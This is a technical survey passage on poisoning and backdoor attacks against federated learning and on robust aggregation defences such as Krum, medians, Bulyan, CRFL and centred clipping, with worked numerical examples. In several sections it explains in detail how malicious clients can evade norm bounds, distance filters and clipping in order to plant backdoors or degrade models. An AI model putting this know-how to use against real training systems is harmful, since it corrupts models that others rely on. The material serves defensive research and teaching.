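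Distributed triggers split the visible pattern that activates a backdoor among the malicious clients. Each client trains on one fragment, such as a few coloured pixels, and the attacker later uses the whole pattern. In the original experiments, the server selected all the malicious clients in the same rounds. When Dao and colleagues selected clients at random, as a real server would, the method was less effective than giving every malicious client the whole pattern with the same number of pixels. It became more effective again when they restored the original selection.

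In other attacks, malicious clients anticipate the honest clients' updates, as in the work of Bhagoji and colleagues, or adapt the trigger to them, as in A3FL. IBA also optimises its trigger, using a separate network to generate the alteration for each image. Dao and colleagues compared these attacks with and without norm-bounding. In the repeated attacks, 10% of clients were malicious and the attack lasted 300 rounds. The table gives the average attack success rate over the last 30 rounds. FEMNIST is another collection of handwriting sorted by writer.

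| Attack | CIFAR-10, plain average | CIFAR-10, norm-bounding | FEMNIST, plain average | FEMNIST, norm-bounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled update in one round | 99.4% | 0.0% | 87.6% | 0.5% |
| Fixed pattern, repeated | 58.2% | 48.9% | 65.2% | 66.9% |
| Distributed pattern, repeated | 37.8% | 9.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Edge case, repeated | 46.6% | 46.8% | 91.6% | 93.8% |
| A3FL, repeated | 96.9% | 90.0% | 60.1% | 64.7% |
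| IBA, repeated | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.6% | 98.0% |

Norm-bounding almost eliminated the attack that relied on scaling but made little difference to most of the others, whose updates were not unusually large. On FEMNIST, even with norm-bounding, the edge-case backdoor stayed above 50% success for 184 rounds after the attack ended, compared with 51 for the fixed pattern. On CIFAR-10 the fixed pattern lasted longer, so using rare inputs does not by itself ensure that a backdoor lasts.

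IBA was the strongest attack in this 2025 comparison, although it dates from 2023. Its trigger already succeeded on up to 60% of CIFAR-10 test images before any malicious client had poisoned its training. To that extent it is an adversarial example, which no limit on updates can prevent. In practice, however, the malicious clients must coordinate their triggers, and each must keep training until the trigger works well enough, which may take longer than the server allows. A3FL's published code allowed pixel values that no real image could contain, and A3FL became much weaker when Dao and colleagues corrected this.

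### Confining the change to a few layers

An update of ordinary total length can still stand out if its direction is unusual. *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers* (Zhuang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) makes the direction less unusual by changing only the layers that carry the backdoor. The attacker trains one model on clean data and continues training a copy on poisoned data. It then replaces the poisoned copy's layers with their clean versions, one at a time, and records how far the attack success rate falls. Starting with the layer that caused the largest fall, it copies poisoned layers into the clean model until the backdoor works almost as well as in the fully poisoned copy. In a five-layer network, one layer was enough.

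The attacker sends the poisoned version of these critical layers. It fills the other layers with the average of its clients' clean models, which is close to what honest clients send. It also simulates the server's filter on its own models and poisons fewer critical layers if the filter would reject the update.

Zhuang and colleagues tested this attack against FLAME and MultiKrum, two filters that discard updates far from the rest, with 10% of clients malicious. The filters accepted between 68% and 100% of the malicious updates, compared with at most 17% for an ordinary backdoor. They accepted only 33–59% of honest updates in the same runs, so a malicious client was more likely to pass than an honest one. If the server reverses changes on which clients disagree, the attacker can reverse its changes to the critical layers in advance, and the server's reversal then restores the backdoor.

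*Poisoning with A Pill*, by Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), applies the same idea to untargeted attacks. The attacker selects a small subnetwork of the global model and runs an existing attack on those weights alone. It then inserts the result into an estimate of an honest update and adjusts the size of both parts so that the whole looks ordinary. Guo and colleagues modified four known attacks this way and tested them on nine aggregation rules, including the plain average. Compared with the original attacks, the modified versions more than doubled the global model's error rate on average and raised it up to sevenfold. These results suggest that a limit on the size of the whole update misses damage concentrated in a few weights, but they do not show how well the method would plant a backdoor.

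### Certifying predictions with clipping and noise

A norm limit bounds how far the model moves. *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) aims to bound how much that movement affects individual predictions. After each round, the server averages the updates, scales down the global model's weight vector if its length exceeds a limit ρ, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight. This limits the size of the model, whereas norm-bounding limits the size of each client's update. After the last round, the server applies the limit ρ once more and makes 1,000 noisy copies of the model. Each copy classifies the input, and the label with the most votes becomes the prediction. This voting method, called randomised smoothing, usually adds noise to the input, but CRFL adds it to the weights.

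The vote changes little when the weights change little, which makes a certificate possible for each test input. The certificate gives a radius r. If the attacker altered each poisoned training example by less than r, the vote provably gives the same label as it would have without the attack. With one malicious client, the radius is

r² = σ² · [−ln(1 − (√a − √b)²)] / [2L²(pγτλq)²C]

In the numerator, a is a lower bound on the winning label's share of the vote and b is an upper bound on the runner-up's share. In the denominator, p is the attacker's share of the average, γ its scale factor, τ its number of local training steps, λ its learning rate and q the poisoned share of each batch. L measures how sensitive training is to changes in the data. C is at most 1 and shrinks as later clean rounds weaken the attack. More noise or a clearer vote increases the radius, and a more aggressive attack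 reduces it.

On the MNIST handwritten digits, Xie and colleagues used 20 clients, σ = 0.01, γ = 10, τ = 30, λ = 0.001 and q = 0.05. If a is 0.7 and b is 0.1, the radius is about 1.3. With pixel values from 0 to 1, turning two pixels from black to white is a change of 1.41, which the certificate would not cover. If the attacker scaled its update by 100, the radius would fall to 0.13. In theory, enough clean rounds after the attack would make the radius as large as desired. But in these experiments ρ was hundreds of times larger than σ, which kept C almost exactly 1, so extra rounds barely increased the largest radius.

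On all three datasets (MNIST, EMNIST and a set of loan records), more noise during training gave larger certified radii but less accurate models. The final vote reduced accuracy only slightly.

The proof requires a convex loss, which deep neural networks do not have, and the experiments used logistic regression, a single-layer model. The formula for L in those experiments covers changes to the input but not the accompanying false label. The proof also assumes that all malicious clients attack together in one round and train normally afterwards, though Xie and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis for each attack. To calculate the radius, the server needs the attacker's scale factor, learning rate and number of training steps, which it cannot observe. A Byzantine client can also send an update that no such settings would produce.

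## Aggregation rules that tolerate malicious updates

A norm limit treats each update separately. The server can also compare the updates in a round and give little or no influence to those far from the majority. Most rules of this kind sort, select or reweight the updates, and have a proof that, if few enough clients are malicious, the result stays near what the honest clients alone would have produced.

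Suppose seven clients each report a change to a single weight. Five are honest and send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.04. The other two are malicious and each send 100, so n = 7 and f = 2. The mean of all seven values is 29.3.

### The median and the trimmed mean

To compute the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the n values it received for each weight and takes the middle one, here 1.1. The median would still be 1.1 if the malicious clients had sent a million, and it would be 1.0 if they had sent −100. As long as fewer than half of the clients are malicious, the median lies between two honest values, so the attackers can only shift it within the honest range.

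For each weight, the coordinate-wise trimmed mean discards a fixed share β of the values at each end and averages the rest. With β = 2/7, the server drops 0.9, one 1.0 and both values of 100, then averages 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 to get 1.1. The server must set β at least as high as the malicious share, so unlike the median, this rule requires guessing f in advance. Both rules sort n values for each of the model's d weights, so the work grows with d · n log n.

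Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, compared both rules with the best that any algorithm could achieve. Suppose each client holds s examples drawn from the same distribution, and a share α = f/n of the clients is malicious. If the loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), no algorithm can guarantee an error in the weights of a smaller order than

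α/√s + 1/√(ns)

The first term is the effect of the malicious clients. The second is the sampling error from having only ns examples. The trimmed mean matches this limit up to constants and logarithmic factors. The median has an additional error of order 1/s, which does not shrink as more clients join. With 1,000 phones, 100 examples on each and 10% of clients malicious, the two terms of the limit are 0.01 and about 0.003, and the median's extra term is 0.01. These numbers are only a rough guide because the constants are unknown, but when clients hold little data, the median's extra error may be as large as the error caused by the malicious clients.

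The proofs assume identically distributed data, smooth losses and gradients without too many extreme values. They also assume that each client sends one gradient per round, whereas clients in federated averaging take many training steps. The simplified error formulas leave out the number of weights, d, which can greatly affect the error. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), if the gradients are only known to have bounded covariance, the worst-case error of both rules grows with √d, because small errors in every coordinate add up. More elaborate estimators avoid this factor, which is 1,000 for a model with a million weights.

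### Krum and Multi-Krum

Krum compares whole updates. Blanchard and colleagues, who designed it, began with a simpler rule that picks the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Two malicious clients working together can defeat it. In the example, one sends 100 and the other sends 17.5, the resulting mean of all seven values. The total for 17.5 is about 8,161, while every honest value has a total of at least 10,028, so the server picks 17.5.

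Krum ignores distant updates. It gives each update i a score

s(i) = sum of ‖Δᵢ − Δⱼ‖² over the n − f − 2 updates Δⱼ closest to Δᵢ

and returns the update with the lowest score. In the original example, with two values of 100, each score covers three neighbours:

| Value sent | Score |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.06 |
| 1.0 (two clients) | 0.02 |
| 1.1 | 0.03 |
| 1.2 | 0.09 |
| 100 (two clients) | about 19,543 |

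Krum scores each client's update by the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of clients and f is the number assumed to be malicious, and selects the update with the lowest score. It requires 2f + 2 < n, which ensures that every score includes at least one honest neighbour, so a malicious update can be selected only if it is close to honest ones. The server has to compare every pair of updates, so the work grows with n²(d + log n), where d is the number of model parameters. With 100 clients there are 4,950 pairs, and the server processes about fifty times as many numbers as it would for a plain average.

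Blanchard and colleagues proved that Krum's output points, on average, within 90 degrees of the true gradient, so that training still makes progress. The proof assumes that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution centred on the true gradient g. They must also be accurate enough to satisfy

η(n, f) · √d · σ < ‖g‖

where √d · σ is the typical distance of an honest update from g and η is a factor that grows with n and f. With 100 clients, ten of them malicious, η is about 20.8, so this distance must be less than 5% of the gradient's length. If a gradient computed from one example is typically off by as much as the gradient's own length, each client has to average at least 431 examples. The condition becomes harder to meet late in training, as the gradient shrinks.

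Krum also discards every update but one. Multi-Krum averages the m updates with the lowest scores. In the example, m = 3 gives 1.03, and m = n − f = 5 gives 1.04, exactly the mean of the honest updates. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, cite several experimental comparisons, including one in the original Krum paper, in which Multi-Krum was more robust than Krum and trained faster. They report that practitioners clearly prefer Multi-Krum.

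### The geometric median

The geometric median is the point z that minimises the weighted sum of its distances to the updates:

p₁‖z − Δ₁‖ + p₂‖z − Δ₂‖ + … + pₙ‖z − Δₙ‖

where pₖ is client k's share of the average. The mean minimises the sum of squared distances, so an update pulls harder on the mean the farther away it is. Each update pulls on the geometric median with a force that depends only on its share, so malicious clients with less than half the total weight cannot drag it arbitrarily far.

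For a single weight, the geometric median is the ordinary median, 1.1 in the example. For several weights, it can differ a lot from the coordinate-wise median. Suppose three honest clients each change a different weight and send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), so the model does not change. The geometric median is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), the same as the mean.

Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, based their method RFA on this rule. They cite a classical result that bounds the distance of the geometric median from any reference point, such as the honest mean. If the malicious share of the weight is θ, the distance is at most

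2(1 − θ)/(1 − 2θ)

times that of the farthest honest update. This factor is 2.25 when θ is 10%, 6 at 40% and 51 at 49%. Pillutla and colleagues also proved that training converges with fewer than half of the devices corrupted, if enough devices take part in each round. That proof covers only least-squares regression with identically distributed data.

No simple formula gives the geometric median, so the server approximates it with Weiszfeld's algorithm. The algorithm starts from a guess, divides each client's weight by the distance of its update from the guess, and takes the weighted average as the next guess, so distant updates have less influence. The work per step grows only with n · d, but a few steps may not be enough. In the example, three steps from the plain mean of 29.3 give 14.7, 7.0 and 3.5, still far from the geometric median of 1.1. Three steps from zero, which means no change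 to the model weight, end at about 1.2.

Each step is a weighted average, so RFA can run on top of secure aggregation. According to Pillutla and colleagues, this takes three times the usual communication. The clients must then calculate their own weights, however, and a malicious client can submit anything instead. Their guarantee therefore excludes Byzantine clients and covers only those that corrupt their data or training but then take part honestly in the aggregation. They note that when the server can see only averages, no rule can withstand clients that cheat during aggregation. A server that sees individual updates can calculate the weights itself, which avoids this problem.

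### Large errors in a single coordinate

Krum judges an update by its distance from others, and in a large model this one number can hide a serious error. Suppose honest updates vary around a common mean with standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates. Each coordinate adds about 2σ² to the squared distance between two honest updates, for a total of 2dσ². If a malicious client sends the common mean itself, which it can estimate from the clients it controls, its squared distance from an honest update is only about dσ². It can then add an error E to one coordinate and remain as close to the honest updates as they are to one another, provided that

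dσ² + E² ≤ 2dσ², or E ≤ σ√d

With a million weights and σ = 0.001, the attacker can shift one weight by 1, a thousand times its normal variation.

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, concluded that a proof of convergence is not enough, since an attacker can use this freedom to make training converge to a poor model. Their remedy, Bulyan, works in two steps:

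1. The server runs a rule such as Krum repeatedly, each time moving the chosen update into a selection, until it has selected n − 2f updates.
2. For each coordinate, it finds the median of the selected values and averages the n − 4f values closest to that median.

Suppose n = 7 and f = 1, and the first step selects five updates, one of them malicious. In one coordinate their values are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 9.0. The median is 1.1, the three values closest to it are 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and their average is 1.1. Averaging all five would have given 2.64.

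The second step works because the selection contains more honest values than the average uses. Any malicious value included in the average must therefore be at least as close to the median as every honest value left out. El Mhamdi and colleagues claim that this reduces the attacker's freedom in each coordinate to order 1/√d.

Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f + 3, so it tolerates malicious clients only if they make up less than a quarter of the total. It also discards many values from honest clients. With 100 clients and f = 20, it selects 60 updates and averages only 20 values per coordinate. The server can compute the distances between updates once and reuse them, so the work grows with n²d, as it does for Krum. Bulyan does not prevent attackers from shifting every coordinate slightly, which is how Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) evaded it in *A Little Is Enough*.

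### Comparing the rules

The rules tolerate different numbers of malicious clients, which matters most in small federations:

| Rule | Condition | Largest f if n = 10 | Largest f if n = 100 | Server's work grows with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 2f < n | 4 | 49 | d · n log n |
| Trimmed mean | 2f < n | 4 | 49 | d · n log n |
| Krum, Multi-Krum | 2f + 2 < n | 3 | 48 | n²(d + log n) |
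| Geometric median | malicious weight below half | 4, with equal weights | 49, with equal weights | n · d per step |
| Bulyan | 4f + 3 ≤ n | 1 | 24 | n²d |

These limits do not show how accurate each rule is below them, and the original proofs measure accuracy in different ways. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, therefore proposed a common standard. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any n updates and any set S of n − f of them,

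‖F(Δ₁, …, Δₙ) − Δ̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) · (sum of ‖Δᵢ − Δ̄_S‖² over all i in S)

where Δ̄_S is the mean of the updates in S. The server does not know which clients are honest, so the condition has to hold for every set that might be the honest one. In words, the squared error is at most κ times the variance of the honest updates.

In the example, the honest values have a variance of 0.0104. The median's squared error is (1.1 − 1.04)² = 0.0036, or 0.35 times the variance. Krum's is 0.0016, or 0.15 times the variance. The plain mean's is about 77,000 times the variance, and the malicious clients could make it as large as they liked, so no κ works for the mean. A single example cannot establish a rule's κ, because κ must hold even for the worst possible updates.

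Allouah and colleagues proved that no rule can have κ below f/(n − 2f), which is 0.125 when ten of 100 clients are malicious. They also calculated κ for the main rules. Ignoring constant factors, it is about 0.14 for the trimmed mean, 1.13 for Krum and 1.27 for both medians in this case. As malicious clients become rarer, the trimmed mean's κ falls towards zero, but the other rules' κ stays near 1. Krum returns a single client's update, which differs from the average even when every client is honest.

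The coefficient also determines how well a model can train. If each client sends its exact gradient and the server applies an (f, κ)-robust rule for T rounds, the squared length of the honest clients' average gradient at the end is at most

4κG² + 4L(ℓ₀ − ℓ*)/T

where ℓ₀ is the initial loss, ℓ* the lowest possible loss, L a measure of the loss function's smoothness and G² a bound on how much honest clients' gradients differ. More rounds shrink the second term but not the first. If all honest clients have the same data distribution and compute exact gradients, G is zero and malicious clients cannot prevent convergence. When their data differ, the remaining error depends on κ, and it can be about eight times as large with Krum as with the trimmed mean in the case of 100 clients.

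Allouah and colleagues also improved the weaker rules with nearest neighbour mixing, in which the server replaces each update with the mean of its n − f nearest neighbours, including itself, before aggregating. In the example, all five honest values become 1.04 and both malicious ones become 40.7, so the median is 1.04, the mean of the honest values. This step reduces the κ of rules such as Krum and the median to the order of f/n.

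Bareilles and colleagues pointed out that a rule satisfies the definition for many values of κ, and published values may be too high. They defined κ* as the smallest value that works and calculated bounds on it. For 100 clients, ten of them malicious, κ* is between 1.2 and 6.6 for Krum and between 0.5 and 2.6 for Multi-Krum with m = 90. These ranges overlap, so they do not prove that Multi-Krum is better in this case, but they are consistent with the experiments that favour it. Bareilles and colleagues present their result as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, but *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) had already used a related measure to give a guarantee for a slightly modified Multi-Krum that tolerates any f below n/2.

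### Backdoors and the cost to accuracy

All these guarantees concern how close the server's result is to the honest average, or whether training converges. A backdoored model can satisfy both. If κ is about 1, the error can be as large as the typical difference between an honest update and the average, and attackers can fit a backdoor into a change of that size.

Krum can even make a backdoor easier to plant. In model replacement, the attacker has to enlarge its update because averaging dilutes it, but Krum selects a single update instead of averaging. Bagdasaryan and colleagues exploited this by training a backdoored model that stayed close to the current global model and submitting it unscaled from every client they controlled. Krum selects from the densest region of updates, and the malicious ones landed there because the honest ones were widely scattered. Submitting identical copies also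 helps, since the distance between them is zero. In a test with 1,000 clients in a single round, an attacker controlling a tiny fraction of them had a very high probability of having its model selected, and that model then became the global model. Multi-Krum does average, so the attacker has to scale its update again while keeping the distance small, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues considered it similarly vulnerable.

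They accepted that the coordinate-wise median protects against model replacement, but objected that it lowers accuracy. Even without an attack, a word-prediction model trained with median-based aggregation reached 16.2% accuracy, compared with 19.3% for ordinary averaging. Part of this loss probably occurs because clients change only the embeddings of words they use. If fewer than half of the clients in a round use a word, the median change to its embedding is zero, and the model cannot learn the word in that round.

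Byzantine-tolerant rules need not assume identically distributed data or a convex loss, although Bagdasaryan and colleagues argued that they must. Yin and colleagues proved error rates for non-convex as well as convex losses, and the convergence bound for (f, κ)-robust rules allows both non-convex losses and data that differ between clients. The rules also differ in how much they reduce accuracy. Pillutla and colleagues found that RFA matched the accuracy of federated averaging on image and language tasks when few updates were corrupt, though it used three times the communication.

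## Small deviations repeated over many rounds

The guarantees for robust rules allow the server's result to differ from the honest average by roughly as much as honest updates differ from one another. An attacker can stay within that limit and push the result in the same direction every round.

### Hiding within the honest spread

The attack in *A Little Is Enough* was built for ordinary distributed training, where all clients draw their data from one distribution. For each weight j, the attacker calculates the mean Δ̄ⱼ and the standard deviation σⱼ of the honest updates. Every malicious client then sends the same value:

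Δ̄ⱼ − zσⱼ

The attacker does not need to see other clients' updates, because it can estimate their mean and spread from the updates its own clients would have sent if they were honest. The number z sets the size of the shift, and the attacker wants the largest z at which the server will still accept the malicious updates.

To control the median, the attacker needs a majority of the values to lie at or beyond its own. It supplies f of them, so it needs this many honest clients whose values happen to lie even further out:

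s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f

If honest values follow a normal distribution, a share Φ(z) of them lies less far out than the malicious value, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The attacker therefore takes the largest z for which

Φ(z) < (n − f − s)/(n − f)

With 50 clients, 12 of them malicious, s is 14 and the right-hand side is 24/38 = 0.632, which gives z ≈ 0.34. With 24 malicious clients, s is 2 and the right-hand side is 24/26 = 0.923, which gives z ≈ 1.43. The paper's first version divided by n instead of n − f, which gives z ≈ 1.75 with 24 malicious clients. Zhang and colleagues use the corrected formula.

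Suppose the honest updates to one weight average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.5. If 12 clients are malicious, each sends 0.10 − 0.34 × 0.5 = −0.07. If 24 are malicious, each sends about −0.62. In both cases the median is likely to be the malicious value, so the weight moves the wrong way. The trimmed mean does little better against 12 malicious clients. It discards the 12 lowest values, but these are probably all honest, since about 14 honest values lie below the malicious ones.

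Krum is also vulnerable. The squared distance between two honest updates is typically 2dσ², and a malicious update with z = 1 is just as close to them. The malicious clients all send the same update, so the distance between their updates is zero. With 51 clients, 12 of them malicious, Krum scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its 37 nearest neighbours. An honest update scores about 74dσ². A malicious one scores 52dσ², because 11 of its neighbours are identical to it, and Krum selects it because it has the lowest score.

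### What the shift did to accuracy

Baruch and colleagues first shifted every client's values, so that no unshifted updates diluted the effect. On CIFAR-10, a shift of 0.5 standard deviations cut accuracy from 59.6% to 28.4%, and a shift of 1.5 standard deviations cut it to 17.5%. On MNIST, the same shifts cut accuracy from 96.1% to 89.0% and 77.8%. Clients' updates vary less on an easy task like MNIST, so a malicious client can change its update less without being detected.

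In a CIFAR-10 experiment, 20% of clients were malicious and shifted their values by one standard deviation (z = 1). Relative to training without an attack, accuracy fell by 66% under Krum, 52% under Bulyan, 45% under a variant of the trimmed mean and 28% under plain averaging. Averaging did best because it dilutes the shift. If 12 of 51 clients shift their values by 1.5 standard deviations, the average moves by only about 0.35 standard deviations. Under Krum, which adopts one client's update whole, 5% of clients were enough to cut accuracy by a third.

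These shifts were larger than the derivation allows. For 12 malicious clients out of 51, the corrected formula gives z ≈ 0.36, whereas the experiments used 1 and 1.5. The attack can evidently do damage without a majority around the median, but the experiments do not test the formula. NeurIPS 2019 reviewers of *A Little Is Enough* also objected that the models and datasets were small, and that the evaluation did not state whether the 12 malicious clients could see the other clients' data.

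### The same room can hold a backdoor

A limit of zσⱼ on each weight restricts how far the attacker can move from the honest average, but the attacker can still choose the direction. With a million weights and z = 0.2, the attacker can move a Euclidean distance of up to 200σ without any single weight looking unusual, and a backdoor may need much less than that.

To find one, the attacker starts from the honest average and trains on doctored examples with a loss like that of constrain-and-scale:

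αL_backdoor + (1 − α) · (sum over j of ((Δⱼ − Δ̄ⱼ)/(zσⱼ))²)

The penalty is small while a weight stays inside its range and grows quickly outside it. After training, the attacker moves any weight still outside its range back to the edge. Baruch and colleagues set both z and α to 0.2, with 12 of 51 clients malicious. The backdoor was meant to make the model label images with a bright 5 × 5 pixel square in the corner as class 0.

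| Measure | Plain average | Trimmed mean | Krum | Bulyan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, MNIST | 36.9% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Attack success, CIFAR-10 | 7.3% | 80.7% | 95.1% | 84.3% |
| General accuracy, MNIST | 96.0% | 95.3% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| General accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 59.1% | 55.6% | 52.5% | 51.9% |

The robust rules again did worse than plain averaging, but averaging lost this advantage when the attacker was less cautious. With z = 1 and α = 0.5 on MNIST, the backdoor succeeded every time under plain averaging, and general accuracy was still 95.6%.

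### Close to the average but pointing the wrong way

For training to make progress, the server's result has to point roughly the same way as the honest average, meaning that the inner product of the two vectors must not be negative. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) observed in *Fall of Empires* that bounding the distance between them does not ensure this. If the honest average is 0.1 and the aggregation rule's error is at most 0.3, the result may be −0.2. The problem gets worse as training converges, because the average gradient shrinks towards zero while the noise in each client's gradient remains.

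In the inner product manipulation attack, every malicious client sends the honest average multiplied by −ε. The best ε depends on the aggregation rule. Against the median, ε should be large so that the malicious values all fall on one side of the honest ones. For example, if three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 and two malicious ones send −4 and −2, the median is −0.1, although the honest average is 0.1.

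Against Krum, ε should be small, so that the malicious updates sit close to the honest ones and to each other. For example, with six honest values of 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5 and three malicious values of −0.1, each malicious value scores 0.0244. The lowest score among the honest values is 0.0304, so Krum returns −0.1.

Xie and colleagues proved that when honest clients outnumber malicious ones by one, an attacker can reverse the median once every coordinate of the average gradient is smaller than σ/√(n − f − 1). With 25 clients (n), 12 of them malicious (f), that threshold is 0.29σ. Krum's convergence proof does not rule this out, because its condition on the noise also fails late in training.

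They tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, of which 12 were malicious against the median and 11 against Krum. Training with the median failed for positive ε and made no progress even when the malicious clients sent only zeros. Krum failed at ε = 0.1, 0.5 and 1 but withstood ε = 10, which explains why it had passed its designers' test, in which the attacker sent a very long vector in the opposite direction. With 11 malicious clients and ε = 0.1, plain averaging would still move the model in the right direction at about half speed, since (14 − 1.1)/25 = 0.52. The experiments assume an attacker who sees every honest gradient and controls nearly half the clients, so they are better evidence of a flaw in the rules than of a likely threat.

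The experiments in *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) use the same formula for both attacks. Malicious clients send an estimate of the honest average plus a multiple of a chosen direction, which is derived from the standard deviations in one attack and is the negative of the average in the other.

### Why rules without memory cannot recover

An aggregation rule's errors would largely cancel out if they were random. Over 10,000 rounds, errors of 0.01 add up to about 1 if their directions are random, but to 100 if they all point the same way. In practice, the honest clients' updates pull the model back as it moves away from its optimum, so it settles where they balance the attacker's updates.

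In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) compared two training problems to prove that no rule that treats each round separately can remove this error.

Two learning problems can give the server the same gradients but have different best models. In the first, every client is honest. Most report the same gradient, but occasionally a client draws a rare example that produces a large gradient in one direction. The rare examples are genuine, so the best model takes them into account. In the second, there are no rare examples, so the best model is different, but malicious clients send fake gradients that imitate those from rare examples. With probability at least one half, the server receives exactly the same collection of gradients in every round of both problems. A rule that ignores which client sent each gradient must then produce the same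 model for both, so it is wrong for at least one of them.

The resulting error in the loss is at least of the order

(f/n) · σ²/μ

where σ² is the variance of honest gradients and μ measures how steeply the loss curves around its minimum. More rounds do not reduce it, and it becomes very large when the loss is nearly flat. The median, trimmed mean, geometric median, Krum and Bulyan are all subject to this limit. The theorem needs f ≥ 4(1 + log T) for T rounds, or at least 41 malicious clients for 10,000 rounds, so it does not strictly cover a federation of ten banks.

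A server that kept records could tell the two problems apart, because the suspicious gradients always come from the same clients only in the second problem. But if the attacker could control a different set of clients in each round, the limit would apply to every method, including those that keep records.

### Client momentum

Karimireddy and colleagues' remedy is for each client to send a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one:

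mᵢ ← (1 − β)gᵢ + βmᵢ

Here gᵢ is client i's new gradient, and β, between 0 and 1, sets how many rounds the average covers, roughly the last 1/(1 − β), or 10 for β = 0.9 and 100 for β = 0.99. Honest clients' noise is independent from round to round, so averaging shrinks its variance by a factor of about 1 − β. Averaging does not shrink a malicious push in a constant direction, so the push is easier to detect against the reduced noise.

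In the example with an honest average of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.5, 24 malicious clients could pull the median down to −0.62. With β = 0.9, the standard deviation falls to about 0.16, and they can pull the median to −0.13. With β = 0.99, the standard deviation falls to 0.05, and they can pull the median only to 0.03, so the weight still moves in the right direction, but more slowly. These figures assume that the true gradient changes little over the rounds being averaged.

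Karimireddy and colleagues proved that momentum combined with a suitable robust rule drives the average squared gradient towards zero, at a rate of order

√((σ²/T) · (1/n + f/n))

The error now approaches zero as the number of rounds grows, which is impossible for methods without memory under the earlier limit. Adding clients reduces the first term in the bracket but not the second. The proof assumes identically distributed data and clients that take part in every round. A phone that the server selects only once has no past gradients to average, so the method suits cross-silo learning much better than cross-device learning.

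Other methods, such as Safeguard, from independent work by Allen-Zhu and colleagues, use history to expel suspicious clients. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that Safeguard filters each round using information from the previous one, so every malicious client can get one enormous update through before the server removes it.

### Centred clipping

The same paper introduced a new aggregation rule. Norm-bounding limits an update's distance from zero, while centred clipping limits its distance from a reference point v, normally the server's result from the previous round:

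v′ = v + (1/n) · (sum over i of (Δᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖Δᵢ − v‖))

Here Δᵢ is the vector client i sends (its momentum, if clients use momentum), and τ is the clipping radius. The server can repeat the step with v′ as the new reference, but one step was usually enough in the experiments.

Suppose five honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and two malicious clients send −100. The reference is the previous result, 1.0, and each client's difference from it is clipped to a magnitude of at most τ = 0.3. The honest differences add up to 0.2 and the clipped malicious differences to −0.6, so the new result is 1.0 − 0.4/7 ≈ 0.94, close to the honest average of 1.04. Norm-bounding with a limit of 1.2, the smallest that leaves every honest update unchanged, would give (5.2 − 2.4)/7 = 0.40.

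Centred clipping also avoids a weakness of rules that look for a typical update. Karimireddy and colleagues trained on an unbalanced version of MNIST in which each class had half as many examples as the one before, with 16 clients and no attacker. The median, geometric median and Krum learned only the two most common classes and reached only 75% accuracy. Centred clipping was unaffected because it shortens unusual updates instead of discarding them. The trimmed mean was also unaffected.

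The formal guarantee for centred clipping is weak. It holds only when at most 10% of clients are malicious, and it bounds the squared error by 4,000 · (f/n) · ρ², where f/n is the fraction of malicious clients and ρ² is the expected squared distance between two honest updates. At 10% the bound is 400ρ², which is too loose to be useful for a real system, though Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to find the best constants.

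In their experiments on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, momentum generally improved every rule, and centred clipping with momentum came close to training without attackers. Without momentum, all the rules, including centred clipping, lost considerable accuracy to the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, so most of the protection against that attack seems to come from momentum. It is unclear how strong the attack was in this test, because the main text lists five malicious clients and the appendix eleven. The appendix reports a z of 1.06, which matches the formula's value for eleven malicious clients; five would give about 0.25.

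### Attacks on the reference point

Every client can work out the reference point v, because it equals the last change in the global model divided by the server's learning rate. A malicious client can therefore send v plus a vector of length τ in any direction, and the server will not clip it. In the example, two clients can each subtract 0.3 from the reference in every round. The result drifts to 0.92 and stays there because the honest clients pull it back. A large model allows much larger harmful deviations, because τ has to be about as large as the distance between honest updates, and the attacker can put the whole deviation into a few harmful directions.

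*Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) introduced an attack of this kind, relocated orthogonal perturbation (ROP). The malicious clients centre their updates near the server's reference point and add a perturbation perpendicular to it. In one set of CIFAR-10 tests covering twelve configurations, accuracy under ROP was between 18% and 58%. It was lower than under inner product manipulation in all twelve and under the attack from *A Little Is Enough* in nine. Simple label flipping left accuracy between 47% and 85%. Momentum and clipping thus limit the attacker, but an attacker who knows the reference point can still disguise malicious updates by keeping them near it.

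### Keeping one direction throughout training

Many attacks recompute their direction in each round from the current honest updates. Malicious clients push in similar directions within a round, but their pushes in different rounds can partly cancel. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2025) introduces PoisonedFL, an attack designed to prevent this cancellation.

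The attacker picks a random sign, plus or minus, for every weight before the attack begins. All malicious clients use these signs in every round, and only the sizes of the changes vary. The attacker sets these sizes using the global model's recent changes, so it doesn't need to know honest clients' data or updates.
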